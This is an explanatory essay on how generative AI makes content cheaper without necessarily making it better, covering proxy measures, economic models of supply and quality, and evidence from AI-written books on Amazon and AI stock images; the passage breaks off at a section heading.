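# When AI Makes Content and Services Cheaper but Not Better: The Consequences for Alignment

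## Lower cost, higher quality, and what a market selects for

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music, video and software on request, often for far less than human labour would cost. This has made many kinds of content and services cheaper to supply, but whether it has also made them better varies by field. The question matters for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want, because new supply passes through some kind of selection before it reaches anyone, such as a search ranking, a recommendation feed, a best-seller list or a user's habit of coming back. Cheaper supply benefits people if what gets selected also helps them.

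### Two kinds of improvement

If a bakery buys an oven that bakes the same loaf for half the money, that is a cost-reducing innovation. If it finds a way of proving the dough that makes a better loaf for the same money, that is a quality-raising one.

Official statistics use a similar distinction. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), a guide to surveying firms about innovation, separates product innovations, which are new or improved goods and services, from business process innovations, which are new or improved ways of making, delivering, selling or administering them. The two types correspond only loosely to higher quality and lower cost. A new product line that uses cheaper materials and sells for less counts as a product innovation, because the manual lists affordability as a product characteristic. Firms also change their processes to raise quality, and a single innovation can be of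 both types. Classifying a use of AI as a product or process innovation therefore shows little about how it changed cost or quality, and one has to assess each separately.

An innovation need not benefit customers. Under the OECD definition, a change that raises a firm's profits is still an innovation even if it gives consumers less than rival products do. A change can also make a service more useful without increasing the firm's sales. Cheaper supply of the same quality does benefit customers if the saving reaches them. If an equally good loaf sells for half the price, customers are better off, especially those who could not afford it before.

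AI can lower cost and raise quality together. In July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) began running an AI system that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather. It beats the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and generates forecasts more than ten times faster with about a thousandth of the energy. But forecasters still need the centre's physics-based model for fine detail, because it works on a 9-kilometre grid and the AI system on a 31-kilometre one. The AI system also depends on physics-based methods for its starting conditions. Weather is an unusually favourable case, since forecasters can check the next day whether a forecast was right.

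In other cases, AI could raise or lower quality, and some economic models allow for both. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (2026) assumes that a human-made work costs *c* and has a quality of 1. An AI-made work costs less, δ*c* with δ between 0 and 1, and has quality *v*, which may be below or above 1.

Surveys give some idea of which kind of improvement firms want from AI. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI. Close to 60% of those businesses used it to improve business operations, the most common purpose, and far fewer used it to develop new products or services. *AI Adoption Research*, a survey of 3,500 firms that the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) commissioned in early 2025, found that 65% of current and prospective users gave efficiency or productivity as a reason for adopting or expanding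 AI, while only 12% named lower costs. "Efficiency" is ambiguous, though, because a firm can use an hour saved to cut its wage bill or to do the job more carefully.

Stated motives are also a weak guide to results. In *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared early adopters' stated reasons for using AI with economic measures from years later. They often found no clear link, though their data were too coarse to isolate the effects. The surveys make it likely that firms mostly use AI for existing work, but they don't show whether customers got something better.

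### Quality and its stand-ins

For a website that publishes recipes, the *delivery cost* is the cost of producing one more recipe and providing it to a user, including the cook's time, ingredients for a trial run, a photograph, and a little server space. The *quality* of a recipe is how much it would be worth to a user who could judge it fully, such as a home cook who knew beforehand how the dish would turn out. Real users have much less information when they choose.

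*Engagement* is measurable use, such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. On the recipe site, it includes the two minutes a visitor spends scrolling past a story about the author's grandmother to reach the ingredients. *User benefit* is how much better off a person is for having used something, by their own considered judgement. A cook benefits, for example, if the dinner turns out well and they are still glad a week later that they made it. Because quality describes the work and benefit describes its effect on a person, one can be high while the other is low. For example, an excellent recipe doesn't benefit someone who loses sleep to read it at two in the morning.

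The site cannot observe benefit directly, so it optimizes a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. One possible proxy is minutes on the page. A recipe that people cook from keeps the page open for an hour, but so does one with a layout so muddled that they have to keep going back to it. Usage, meaning how much people buy, read, play or rate a work, is another common proxy for quality, with similar weaknesses.

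Customers can complain about a product for reasons other than its quality. *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (Ma and Deng, 2026) studied large US companies from 2009 to 2021 and found that AI in products drew more complaints than AI in internal processes. Ma and Deng's explanation is that customers notice AI features and feel threatened by them, over their privacy or jobs for example, but rarely see changes to internal processes. If they are right, a firm that used complaints as a proxy for quality would partly be measuring how visible its AI was to customers.

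*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high scores on its measure. An editor who picks the better-rated of two pancake recipes applies very little, while a site that shows only the top-rated of ten thousand applies a great deal, which makes any flaw in the ratings matter more.

In AI research, *alignment* usually refers to whether an AI system does what its designers or users want. By extension, a system or the market around it is aligned to the extent that it selects for what benefits the user. A recipe search that ranks dishes by whether people are later glad they cooked them is better aligned than one that ranks pages by how much people scroll, even if every recipe in the second is edible and nobody involved means any harm.

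### A publisher with 1,000 to spend

Suppose a small publisher has a budget of 1,000. An article costs 100 to write and another 100 to check, so the publisher can buy five checked articles or ten unchecked ones. Then an AI system cuts the cost of writing to 1, while the cost of checking stays the same. With the same budget, the publisher can now buy about ten checked articles or 1,000 unchecked ones.

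The publisher can now afford about twice as many checked articles as before, or it can stay at five, spend 505 and lower its prices. But quality has become more expensive relative to quantity. The money that pays for one checked article used to pay for two unchecked ones, and now it pays for 101.

Both things are true at once, and the second is easy to miss because no price has risen. If writing costs *w* and checking costs *k*, a checked article costs (*w* + *k*)/*w* unchecked ones, which is 1 + *k*/*w*. All that matters for this ratio is how the cost of checking compares with the cost of writing. The result therefore depends heavily on what AI does to checking:

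| | Before AI | AI cuts writing only | AI also cuts checking to 10 | AI also cuts checking to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an unchecked article | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a checked article | 200 | 101 | 11 | 2 |
| Unchecked articles for 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checked articles for 1,000 | 5 | about 10 | about 91 | 500 |
| Unchecked articles given up for one checked | 2 | 101 | 11 | 2 |

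The Alchian-Allen theorem, named after the two economists who published it in 1964, describes this effect in reverse. Borcherding and Silberberg illustrate it in *Shipping the Good Apples Out* with a question from a *Seattle Times* reader, who asked in 1975 why Washington apples were so small in Washington's own shops. Suppose a good apple costs 10 cents locally and a poor one costs 5, so that a good apple costs as much as two poor ones. Shipping either apple to the East adds 5 cents, which raises the prices there to 15 and 10. A good apple now costs only as much as one and a half poor ones, so people in the East eat a higher proportion of good apples. For a publisher, the cost of writing is like the shipping charge. It applies to both good and poor articles, so removing it makes poor articles cheaper relative to good ones and shifts the choice towards them.

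Trade data provide decent evidence for the theorem. In *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, Hummels and Skiba (2003) studied the 1994 imports of six countries in the Americas, across more than 5,000 categories of goods. Where shipping cost twice as much, the average price before shipping was 80 to 141% higher, which they interpreted as a shift towards better goods. Tariffs, which rise with the price of the good, had the opposite effect. Applying this result to articles is an analogy, but the mechanism requires only a cost that is the same for both grades.

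The theorem holds real income constant, so it isolates the effect of relative prices and leaves out the fact that 1,000 now buys much more. Borcherding and Silberberg accept that a strong enough income effect can undo the result. The theorem also requires the two grades to be close substitutes. A checked and an unchecked article are nearly that for someone who wants ten minutes' reading on a train, but not at all for someone looking up the dose of a medicine.

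The weakest assumption in the publisher's case is probably that checking stays at 100, though science offers some support for it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to work as a rough filter, and that AI has weakened this filter without making papers comparably easier to verify. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before publication, began to require that survey articles pass peer review first, because AI had made papers without new results so easy to write. Ma also points out that every reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument. Readers of the publisher's articles would repeat each other's work in the same way. If the publisher saves 100 by skipping a check, and fifty readers each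 spend time worth 10 finding out whether they can trust the article, the readers lose time worth 500 in total.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a version of this argument for the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time. This gives firms a reason to deploy unverified work, some of which will satisfy "measurable proxies while violating unmeasured intent", or, in the terms above, score well and bring little benefit.

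However, checking can get cheaper too, and for some things it was never expensive. Catalini and colleagues themselves note that the first widely adopted AI products were in areas such as chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds. In mathematics, the language Lean lets a computer check a proof step by step. Better AI systems may also write drafts that need less checking, in which case unchecked work would no longer necessarily be worse. Ma doubts that this would be enough, since anyone who profits from volume can go on using a less reliable system. That seems right about the worst suppliers but less persuasive about the typical one. In DSIT's survey, 84% of firms using AI reported at least some human input or checking of what it produced, and only 2% reported none. These figures are self-reported and date from early 2025, but they suggest that firms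 have not generally given up on checking.

Even with the same technology and prices, what the publisher does with its 1,000 depends on how it makes money. If it sells a ten-article newsletter to subscribers who cancel when they catch mistakes, a thousand unchecked articles are of no use to it. Before AI it could not afford to fill the issue with checked articles, and now it nearly can. If it instead runs a website and advertisers pay it for each visit, a checked article must now draw more than 101 times as many visits as an unchecked one to be worth making, up from twice as many before AI. That threshold holds at least until readers run out of time for more unchecked articles.

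The website would still serve its readers well if visits reliably went to the better articles. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* similarly assumes that higher quality brings more engagement, and therefore more revenue. If so, engagement is a good proxy for quality, and creators who pursue engagement will also pursue quality. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) instead assumes that the volume of AI-made content harms everyone, including people who buy only high-quality human work. Cheaper AI production then lowers prices but can still leave society worse off if that harm is large enough. Each conclusion depends on its assumption, and neither assumption is safe to make for all content and services. If production gets cheaper but quality stays the same, what determines whether the extra supply serves users or only holds their attention?

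## How cheaper production changes the number and quality of works

Additional works can serve users only if users prefer some of them to what they already had. Economists debated how often this happens long before generative AI, when the internet made it cheap to stock and sell books, music and films.

### The long tail and its critics

A shop pays rent on its shelves, so it stocks only what sells. *The Long Tail*, Anderson's 2004 article for *Wired*, reports that an average record shop had to sell at least two copies of a CD a year to justify its half inch of shelf, and a cinema needed at least 1,500 people over two weeks to justify showing a film. An online shop has almost no such costs, so an obscure song earns as much per sale as a hit. In a ranking of works by popularity, the hits form a tall head and the rest form a *long tail* of works that each attract few people. Anderson argued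 that the tail could add up to a market as large as the head. He reported that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles, the number an average Barnes & Noble carried.

*Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, 2003) estimated what this variety was worth to readers in consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. Online bookshops' wider choice added between $731 million and $1.03 billion of consumer surplus in 2000, at least five times as much as readers gained from stronger competition and lower prices. The estimate relies on a power law (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, 2009, *A Longer Tail?*), in which sales fall by the same proportion each time a book's sales rank doubles, so even very obscure titles sell a little. MIT Sloan Management Review's *From Niches to Riches* put the share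 of Amazon's sales in books that a physical shop wouldn't normally stock at 30 to 40%, which is lower than Anderson's figure but still large.

Elberse (2008), in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*, objected that the tail of obscure titles was getting longer without getting fatter. At Rhapsody, a music service with more than a million tracks, the top 10% of tracks took 78% of plays over three months in 2006, and the top 1% took 32%. In a sample of nearly 5,500 home videos, the number of titles that sold only a few copies in a given week almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, while the number that sold none quadrupled. Customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD rental service, gave obscure titles lower ratings on average. Even those who rented something from the most obscure tenth of the catalogue took only 8% of their rentals from it, and 34% from the most popular tenth.

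Anderson and Elberse disagree less about the facts than it seems. Both used data from Rhapsody. Anderson reported that tracks outside the top 10,000 got more plays in total than those inside it, and Elberse found that tracks outside the top 1%, which was about 10,000 tracks, got 68% of plays. Elberse compares the hits with a catalogue that keeps growing, whereas Anderson compares the catalogue with what a physical shop could hold. The shop is the better comparison for judging what users gained, because it is what they would otherwise have had. The low ratings of obscure films are a more serious problem for Anderson. But the people who rented the most obscure films were also the heaviest users, with 50 rentals in six months against 20 for those who rented popular ones. Some of them had probably already seen the hits they wanted, and for them a mediocre film may still have been better than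 none.

### Nobody knows which works will succeed

The long tail mostly concerns access to existing works. Cheaper production also adds works that nobody would otherwise have made. One might expect these to be the weakest, since people would already have made the promising ones.

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, showed how cheaper production can add hits as well as marginal works. Suppose a record label releases a song if it expects the song to earn more than the cost of releasing it, and this cost falls from 1,000 to 100. If labels could predict earnings perfectly, every additional song would earn between 100 and 1,000, and none would do better than the weakest song already on sale. But the screenwriter William Goldman's remark about films, "nobody knows anything", applies to music too. Some songs that a label expects to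 earn 200 will earn 50,000, and the label will release them only at the lower cost.

Recorded music was a good test. Its worldwide revenue had fallen by 70% since 1999, yet the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 because recording and distribution became much cheaper. Aguiar and Waldfogel used 2011 track sales to estimate how much each song appealed to American listeners. They tried to predict that appeal from things a label could know in advance, such as the artist's past sales, the genre and the label itself. Their forecast explained about 32% of the variation in appeal.

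Next, they asked what listeners would have lost if only a third of that year's new songs had come out. With perfect foresight, the missing songs would have been those that turned out least popular, and losing them would have cost listeners $0.51 million of surplus in 2011. With realistic foresight, they would have been the songs that looked least promising beforehand, and the loss would have been $10.09 million, 19.82 times as much. The ratio was 11.57 on a broader measure, which adds the sellers' revenue and subtracts the cost of releasing the songs.

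These sums are small for an industry with $7 billion of sales, partly because listeners would still have had more than two million older songs. Counting all the songs that cheaper release had made possible since about 2000 raises the gain to listeners only to $43.49 million. The ratio also depends heavily on how well labels can forecast. If the forecast explained 43% of the variation instead of 32%, the ratio would fall from nearly 20 to about 7.6. Aguiar and Waldfogel put it at "more than fifteen" in an earlier version of the paper. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. When success is hard to predict, much of the value of cheap entry comes from works that didn't look worth making.

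Two further reasons for caution are that Aguiar and Waldfogel infer a song's quality from its sales, and that their welfare calculation leaves out the effort of finding good songs, which they accept a full account should include. They do have some evidence that listeners managed to find good songs, since independent labels and new artists took a growing share of the best-seller lists.

### A model of draws

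Aguiar and Waldfogel compare cheaper entry to taking more draws from an urn of possible works. Digital recording gave musicians more draws from much the same urn, but AI could also change what is in the urn. It might help good writers write better, or let people who can't write well publish anyway. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), a study of AI's effect on books, sets out a simple model that allows for both effects.

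In the model, each period brings *N* new works. Their qualities follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and spread σ, the standard deviation. In the simplest version, consumer surplus per person is proportional to

log(1 + Σ exp(quality)),

where the sum covers all the works on offer. The exponential means that a work one unit better than another attracts about 2.7 times as many users. The 1 represents the option of choosing nothing. The logarithm reflects the fact that works compete for the same users, so the thousandth work adds much less than the tenth.

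The work at any given rank gets better if *N* rises and the distribution stays the same, because there are more chances of a good one, and gets worse if μ falls and *N* stays the same. If *N* rises while μ falls, the result depends on the size of each change. The table shows these cases with σ = 1, where the quality of the *k*th-best work is the level that *k* works reach on average.

| | Before | *N* rises | μ falls | Both | Both, with a larger fall in μ |
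|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of works, *N* | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Average quality, μ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Best work | 3.09 | 3.54 | 2.59 | 3.04 | 2.54 |
| 5th-best work | 2.58 | 3.09 | 2.08 | 2.59 | 2.09 |
| 100th-best work | 1.28 | 2.05 | 0.78 | 1.55 | 1.05 |
| log(1 + Σ exp(quality)) | 7.4 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

Suppose AI raises *N* from 1,000 to 5,000 and lowers mean quality, μ, by 0.5. Before AI, the 100th-best work was at the cutoff for the top 10%, which is 1.28 above the mean. Afterwards it is at the cutoff for the top 2%, which is 2.05 above the new mean, so its quality rises from 1.28 to 1.55. The quality of the 5th-best work barely changes, and that of the best falls slightly, from 3.09 to 3.04. Quality at every percentile falls by 0.5, so a critic who reviewed new works at random would report a decline, but a reader who chose from the top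 hundred would mostly find better works than before.

If μ falls by 1 instead, the 100th-best work gets worse too, dropping from 1.28 to 1.05. With five times as many works, the 100th-best work improves if the mean falls by less than about 0.77, but the best work improves only if the mean falls by less than 0.45. Extra draws raise the maximum slowly because the bell curve thins out so quickly at the top. In this model, adding many works that are weaker on average is more likely to improve the good-but-not-outstanding range than to produce a new masterpiece.

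The surplus figures in the last row are more favourable to abundance. Only their order means much, since their size depends on how the works compare with choosing nothing. Surplus is higher than at the start even when μ falls by 1 and the best, 5th-best and 100th-best works have all got worse. μ would have to fall by about 1.6 to cancel the benefit of having five times as many works. Surplus holds up because the formula assumes that each person has their own random liking for each work, so a larger choice gives everyone a better chance of finding something that suits them. That assumption is plausible for novels but much less so for a thousand nearly identical guides to the same city.

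*Quality dilution* is a fall in average quality caused by the entry of many weaker works. On its own, it can't make the work at any given rank worse. If AI added 4,000 poor works to the original 1,000, all the original works would still be there. The best work gets worse in the example only because the model redraws all 5,000 works from the lower distribution. For that to happen in practice, AI would have to affect the works people would have made anyway, for instance by leading good writers to give up or rush. A falling average is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the best works have become worse too.

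The number of good works added depends on the spread of quality as well as the average. Suppose the 4,000 additional works have an average quality of −0.5. With a spread of 1, about 150 of them would be at least as good as the old 100th-best work. With a spread of 0.5, fewer than one would be, on average. Reimers and Waldfogel likewise argue that if AI-written books are poor on average and very alike, they will add almost nothing that readers want, however many there are.

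### A ceiling on quality and a hollow middle

Zhang and Zhang's *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* models AI as able to produce works very cheaply, but only up to a fixed level of quality. In the model, the cost of human work rises with the square of its quality.

For example, suppose that a work of quality *q* costs a human *q*² to make, that AI can make works of quality up to 5 for 1.5 each, and that everything sells at cost. Before AI, a buyer who valued each unit of quality at 14 did best with a work of quality 7, which was worth 98 to them and cost 49, leaving a surplus of 49. With AI, the same buyer can get a work of quality 5, worth 70, for 1.5. That raises the surplus to 68.5, so the buyer switches to the lower-quality work.

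Human work just above AI's quality ceiling is hard to sell because it costs much more than AI work and is only slightly better. In this example, only buyers who value quality at more than about 19.7 per unit still choose human work, and they want a quality of nearly 10, so nobody buys work with a quality between 5 and that level. Zhang and Zhang call this gap the "middle-class hollow", and in their model the creators who used to fill it switch to AI or leave.

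The buyer in the example ends up with a worse work but is better off. Cheaper supply can therefore benefit users even when they choose lower-quality works, as long as they can judge what they are getting and the saving reaches them. The makers of quality 7 works lose. It is less clear how long the gap would stay in one place, because the model keeps the ceiling fixed while AI systems keep improving.

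### Finding the good works

The gains described so far depend on users being able to find the works they would like. Consider a reader who picks ten new works at random, samples each and reads the best one. In the main example, with five times as many works and a mean 0.5 lower, the best of the ten would have an average quality of 1.54 before AI and 1.04 afterwards. The drop is the full 0.5 because a reader who still samples only ten works gets no benefit from the larger number available. About 187 works are now at least as good as the old 100th-best, up from 100, but the reader would have to sample about 27 works to find one, up from 10.

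Anderson expected recommendation software to solve this problem. *Touching the Void*, a mountaineering book from 1988, was nearly out of print when a newer book on a similar subject became a best-seller. Amazon began to recommend the old book to the new one's readers, and it eventually outsold the new one by more than two to one. Anderson accepted that much of the tail was bad, but thought a bad track online "just sits harmlessly on some server". Anderson also urged film companies to release their archives without much selection, since "it's more expensive to evaluate than to release". As with the publisher's unchecked articles, this leaves users to sort the good from the bad.

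How easily people can find works also affects how much attention obscure ones get. *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester, 2011) studied how search costs affect the concentration of sales, using data from a retailer that sold through more than one channel. As supply grows, users can benefit from the larger choice if search gets easier, but if it gets harder, they may fall back on names they already know, however good the new works are.

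Zhang and Zhang treat the harm from extra AI works as a congestion cost. In their model, a buyer who values quality at θ per unit, and pays a price *p* for a work of quality *q*, receives

θ*q* − *p* − β ln(1 + η*D*),

where *D* is the volume of AI-made content, η is a scaling factor and β is the buyer's sensitivity to noise. The last term is the congestion cost, which is the same for every buyer. When β is 0.5, total welfare rises steadily as AI content spreads. At higher values it rises and then falls, and from about 2.5 it drops sharply. Their proof has some of the buyers who care most about quality give up on the market. That is odd, because under their own formula the first people to stop buying any given work would be those who care least about quality.

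To add a similar congestion penalty to the model of draws, one can subtract β times the logarithm of the number of works from surplus. In the main example, having five times as many works adds about 1.6 to surplus, the lower mean subtracts 0.5, and congestion subtracts 1.6β. Users then gain only if β is below about 0.7, so a fairly modest congestion penalty could cancel the gain from a larger choice. This figure isn't comparable with Zhang and Zhang's 2.5 because the two models use different scales.

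Zhang and Zhang use illustrative values of β rather than estimates from data. They also run a simulation with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers, in which the supply of works collapses and then partly recovers. But they set its parameters so that some human creators would survive and others would not, so the simulation is weak evidence of how many will survive. β probably varies a lot between users, depending on the filter they rely on. It would be close to zero for someone whose recommendations rarely include a bad book, and much higher for someone who has to start reading each book to find out whether it is bad.

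## What AI has done to books, images, music and social feeds

Amazon's e-book shop is a good place to test the model of draws, because almost anyone can publish there and each title's page shows how many readers have rated it. Reimers and Waldfogel built the model to interpret data from this shop, and they have revised their results more than once since January 2026. Further evidence comes from stock images, music and online art, mostly based on cruder measures.

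### New books on Amazon

Authors and publishers released about ten million English-language e-books on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. For the May 2026 version of their study, Reimers and Waldfogel drew a random sample of 331,360 of them, taking equal numbers from each of Amazon's 30 categories in each month and weighting them to represent the full ten million. They had no sales figures for these books, so they measured usage by the number of ratings each had received by April 2026. Ratings are a reasonable but noisy guide to sales. In older data covering both, the correlation between their logarithms was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months.

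Older books have had more time to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel projected each book's total to six years after release. To do this, they counted ratings in February and again in April and worked out how fast ratings grow as a book ages. The figures for books from late 2025 are partly a forecast, which assumes that new books will gather ratings at the same pace as older ones did.

They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through an AI-text detector from Pangram Labs, a company that sells such tools. They counted a book as an AI book unless the detector judged its whole preview to be human-written. This misses AI text later in a book and groups lightly assisted books with those AI wrote outright, although only about 5% of previews came out as mixed. A rough check without the detector assumes that people kept publishing at the 2022 rate and that AI accounted for all the growth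 since. On that assumption, AI books made up 58% of releases in 2025, compared with 53% according to the detector.

Monthly book releases rose from about 100,000 before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Growth varied widely by subject. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, but slightly fewer new books on education and teaching.

The average new book got worse by every measure in the study. Within the same category and month, a typical AI book received 61% fewer ratings than a typical human-written one, and its average rating was 0.2 stars lower. But the number of moderately popular books went up. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the 100 most-rated new books in each category and month were no more popular than before, but the next thousand were more popular. The May version finds no improvement in the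 top 200, perhaps only because it sorts books into wider bands. Below about 600th place, when a category had 10% more releases, the book at a given rank had roughly 12% more ratings.

Some of these middling books reach a fair number of people. According to the January estimates, a book ranked 100th in its category and month sells an average of 2,291 copies in five years, and one ranked 1,000th sells an average of 397. The medians are much lower, at 686 and 57.

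### Who publishes with AI

Critics call low-quality AI-made content "slop", and users of the book site Goodreads keep lists of titles they consider slop. Some publishers of these books seem to rely on volume alone. One author in the January data had 456 titles with 37 ratings in total. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes a man who has 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon and tries to add ten a week.

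The word "slop" implies both that AI made something and that it is bad. To separate these claims, Reimers and Waldfogel looked at who uses AI. They collected every book released since 2008 in eight small subcategories, such as economics and US travel, and ran an AI-text detector on 9,120 recent ones. More than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. Among established authors, the more successful ones used AI less.

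This selection explains most of the difference in popularity. In 2025, AI books in these subcategories received 78% fewer ratings than other books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and non-AI books by the same author, the gap was only 29%. Even that gap may overstate how much AI harms a book, since authors may use it mainly for the projects they care about least. The same-author gap was 35% in 2023. Reimers and Waldfogel take the decline as a sign that the technology has improved, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

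Established authors also released more books from 2024 onwards than before, and according to the newest version of the study, their output of books without AI held steady.

### How much readers gained

In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that readers would gain a quarter to a half more consumer surplus "in steady state". They compared two imaginary catalogues, one in which all existing books came from the process that produced the releases of 2020 to 2022, and one in which they all came from the process of 2023 to 2025. With equal numbers of books, the second catalogue was worth 13% less to readers. It was worth 21% more with the actual growth in releases, from 3.6 million to 6.7 million, and 53% more with three times as many books. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from 1 May, gives gains of only about 5% and 10% for the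 same two increases and doesn't explain the change.

For the full revision in May, Reimers and Waldfogel used the detector to compare all of a year's new books with just those that contained no AI text. They estimated that AI books added 7.2% to surplus in 2025. In January they could not tell the two kinds of book apart, so they attributed every difference between the periods to AI. They also assumed a whole catalogue built at the new rate, whereas the May estimate covers one year's releases. Readers have all the older books as well, so their gain from books as a whole would be smaller than 7.2%.

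In the newest version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) say that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly". This newest wording is the one to rely on, and it makes the January figures look much too high. "Usage" has also replaced "Quality" in the title, and it describes the data better because the May version defined quality as whatever leads people to buy a book.

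The table uses the May figures. The third and fifth rows are calculations from the others.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New e-books (millions) | 1.29 | 1.76 | 1.84 | 3.08 |
| Share containing AI text | near 0 | 23% | 34% | 53% |
| New e-books without AI text (millions) | about 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Surplus added by AI books | – | 0.4% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| AI books' share of usage, as implied by that gain | – | 1% | 6% | 12% |

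The last row follows from the demand model in the May version. If AI books make up a share *a* of usage, surplus with them is roughly (1 − *a*)^−(1−σ) times surplus without them. Here σ measures how closely books substitute for one another, not the spread of quality as in the model of draws. Reimers and Waldfogel set it at 0.443. A gain of 7.2% implies that *a* was about 12%. If AI books had been as popular as human-written ones, *a* would have been 53% and the gain about 50%.

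AI has added a weaker group of books with very few hits, while the number and popularity of human-written books look much the same as before. This is the milder kind of quality dilution, in which the average book gets worse but the 100th-best book doesn't. The AI books are also improving, or at least finding more readers, since their share of usage rose much faster than their share of releases.

The demand model also leaves out search costs, which could cancel a gain as small as 7.2%.

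Usage also doesn't show whether readers benefited. Travel had both the fastest growth and the highest AI share of any category, but a buyer who gives a Lisbon guide one star because half the restaurants in it don't exist still adds to its number of ratings. Buyers may not know that they are choosing an AI-generated book, because Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers. Average star ratings are closer to a measure of benefit, and they are lower for AI books, but they leave out everyone who didn't leave a rating.

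### What the new books did to sales

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels through an AI detector and matched each novel to daily sales figures from a large publisher's records. Novels with more than a quarter of their text classified by the detector as AI-generated made up 20% of titles, 12.1% of early sales and 10% of the best-selling 5% of titles. One of these novels sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000.

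Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Some readers evidently find these books good enough to buy, though none of the novels in the sample included a disclosure about whether they contained AI text.

Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise that the number of books grew 38-fold in three years while quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. This comparison overstates the gap, because their book count is cumulative from January 2023 and would have risen 13-fold over the 13 quarters even at a constant rate of release. A fairer test is how much novels earned within 90 days of release. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, this revenue per book fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight for novels without AI text. The exception among novels without AI text was fantasy and horror, where revenue per book rose by 35%. AI text appeared latest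 in that genre and was least common there.

That pattern suggests that AI books reduce what human authors earn per title, but it doesn't prove it, because genres differ in other ways and revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell. It is consistent with the finding that established authors keep publishing, since they can release as many books as before and earn less from each. Readers would lose out if lower earnings eventually led good authors to stop, and that could take years to show.

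Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much of each book consisted of expressions that appear in at most five other books and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. Krass reports that among the top 50 sellers, these expressions made up 45% of the writing in novels with substantial AI text. Overlap was higher in the AI novels that earned more, so a book can evidently sell well and still add little that is new. Human-written novels showed no link between overlap and earnings.

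### Stock images

Unlike the book studies, one study of images has a market without AI to compare with. In December 2022 a large stock-image platform began to accept AI images if artists labelled them, but for legal reasons it barred AI images of real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the brand images as a control group. Their data cover 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brand names. All images cost buyers the same, so price changes can't explain the results.

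Goldberg presented newer estimates in May 2026 in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

| Effect of allowing AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | about −13% | −15% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Sales | +39% | +82% |
| Quality of new images | +2% | +10% |

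The two sets of estimates agree on the direction of every effect but differ considerably on size, so the directions are more reliable than the sizes. Supply grew, human artists did worse, and buyers bought more images overall. Sales grew less than supply, so the average image became less likely to sell. The estimates may somewhat overstate the effect on human artists, because any who moved into branded pictures to avoid AI competition would have raised output in the control group.

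Goldberg and Lam measure an image's quality with a model that predicts from its features how likely it is to sell, trained on sales from before AI images arrived. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, such a model would pick the one that sold about 72% of the time. A rise in quality therefore means that new images look more like those that used to sell. This measure is also a stand-in based on usage, but usage is probably a better guide to quality for stock images than for travel guides, because a buyer who needs a picture of a tennis ball can judge it at a glance.

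The evidence on variety is mixed. The 2025 version reported that variety rose by 28 to 35%, based on how much new images differed from the average older image under the same search term. By that measure, a thousand AI images that all looked alike would still count as varied if they looked different from the older ones. The 2026 estimates suggest that something like this happened, since AI images cluster heavily in a few types.

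Average quality rose for images but fell for books. One likely reason is that the image platform reviews every submission by hand and rejects redundant or technically poor work, while Amazon accepts almost everything. Another is that weaker human artists gave up, which is how Goldberg interprets a 2% rise in quality among images made without AI.

### Illustrators with and without AI

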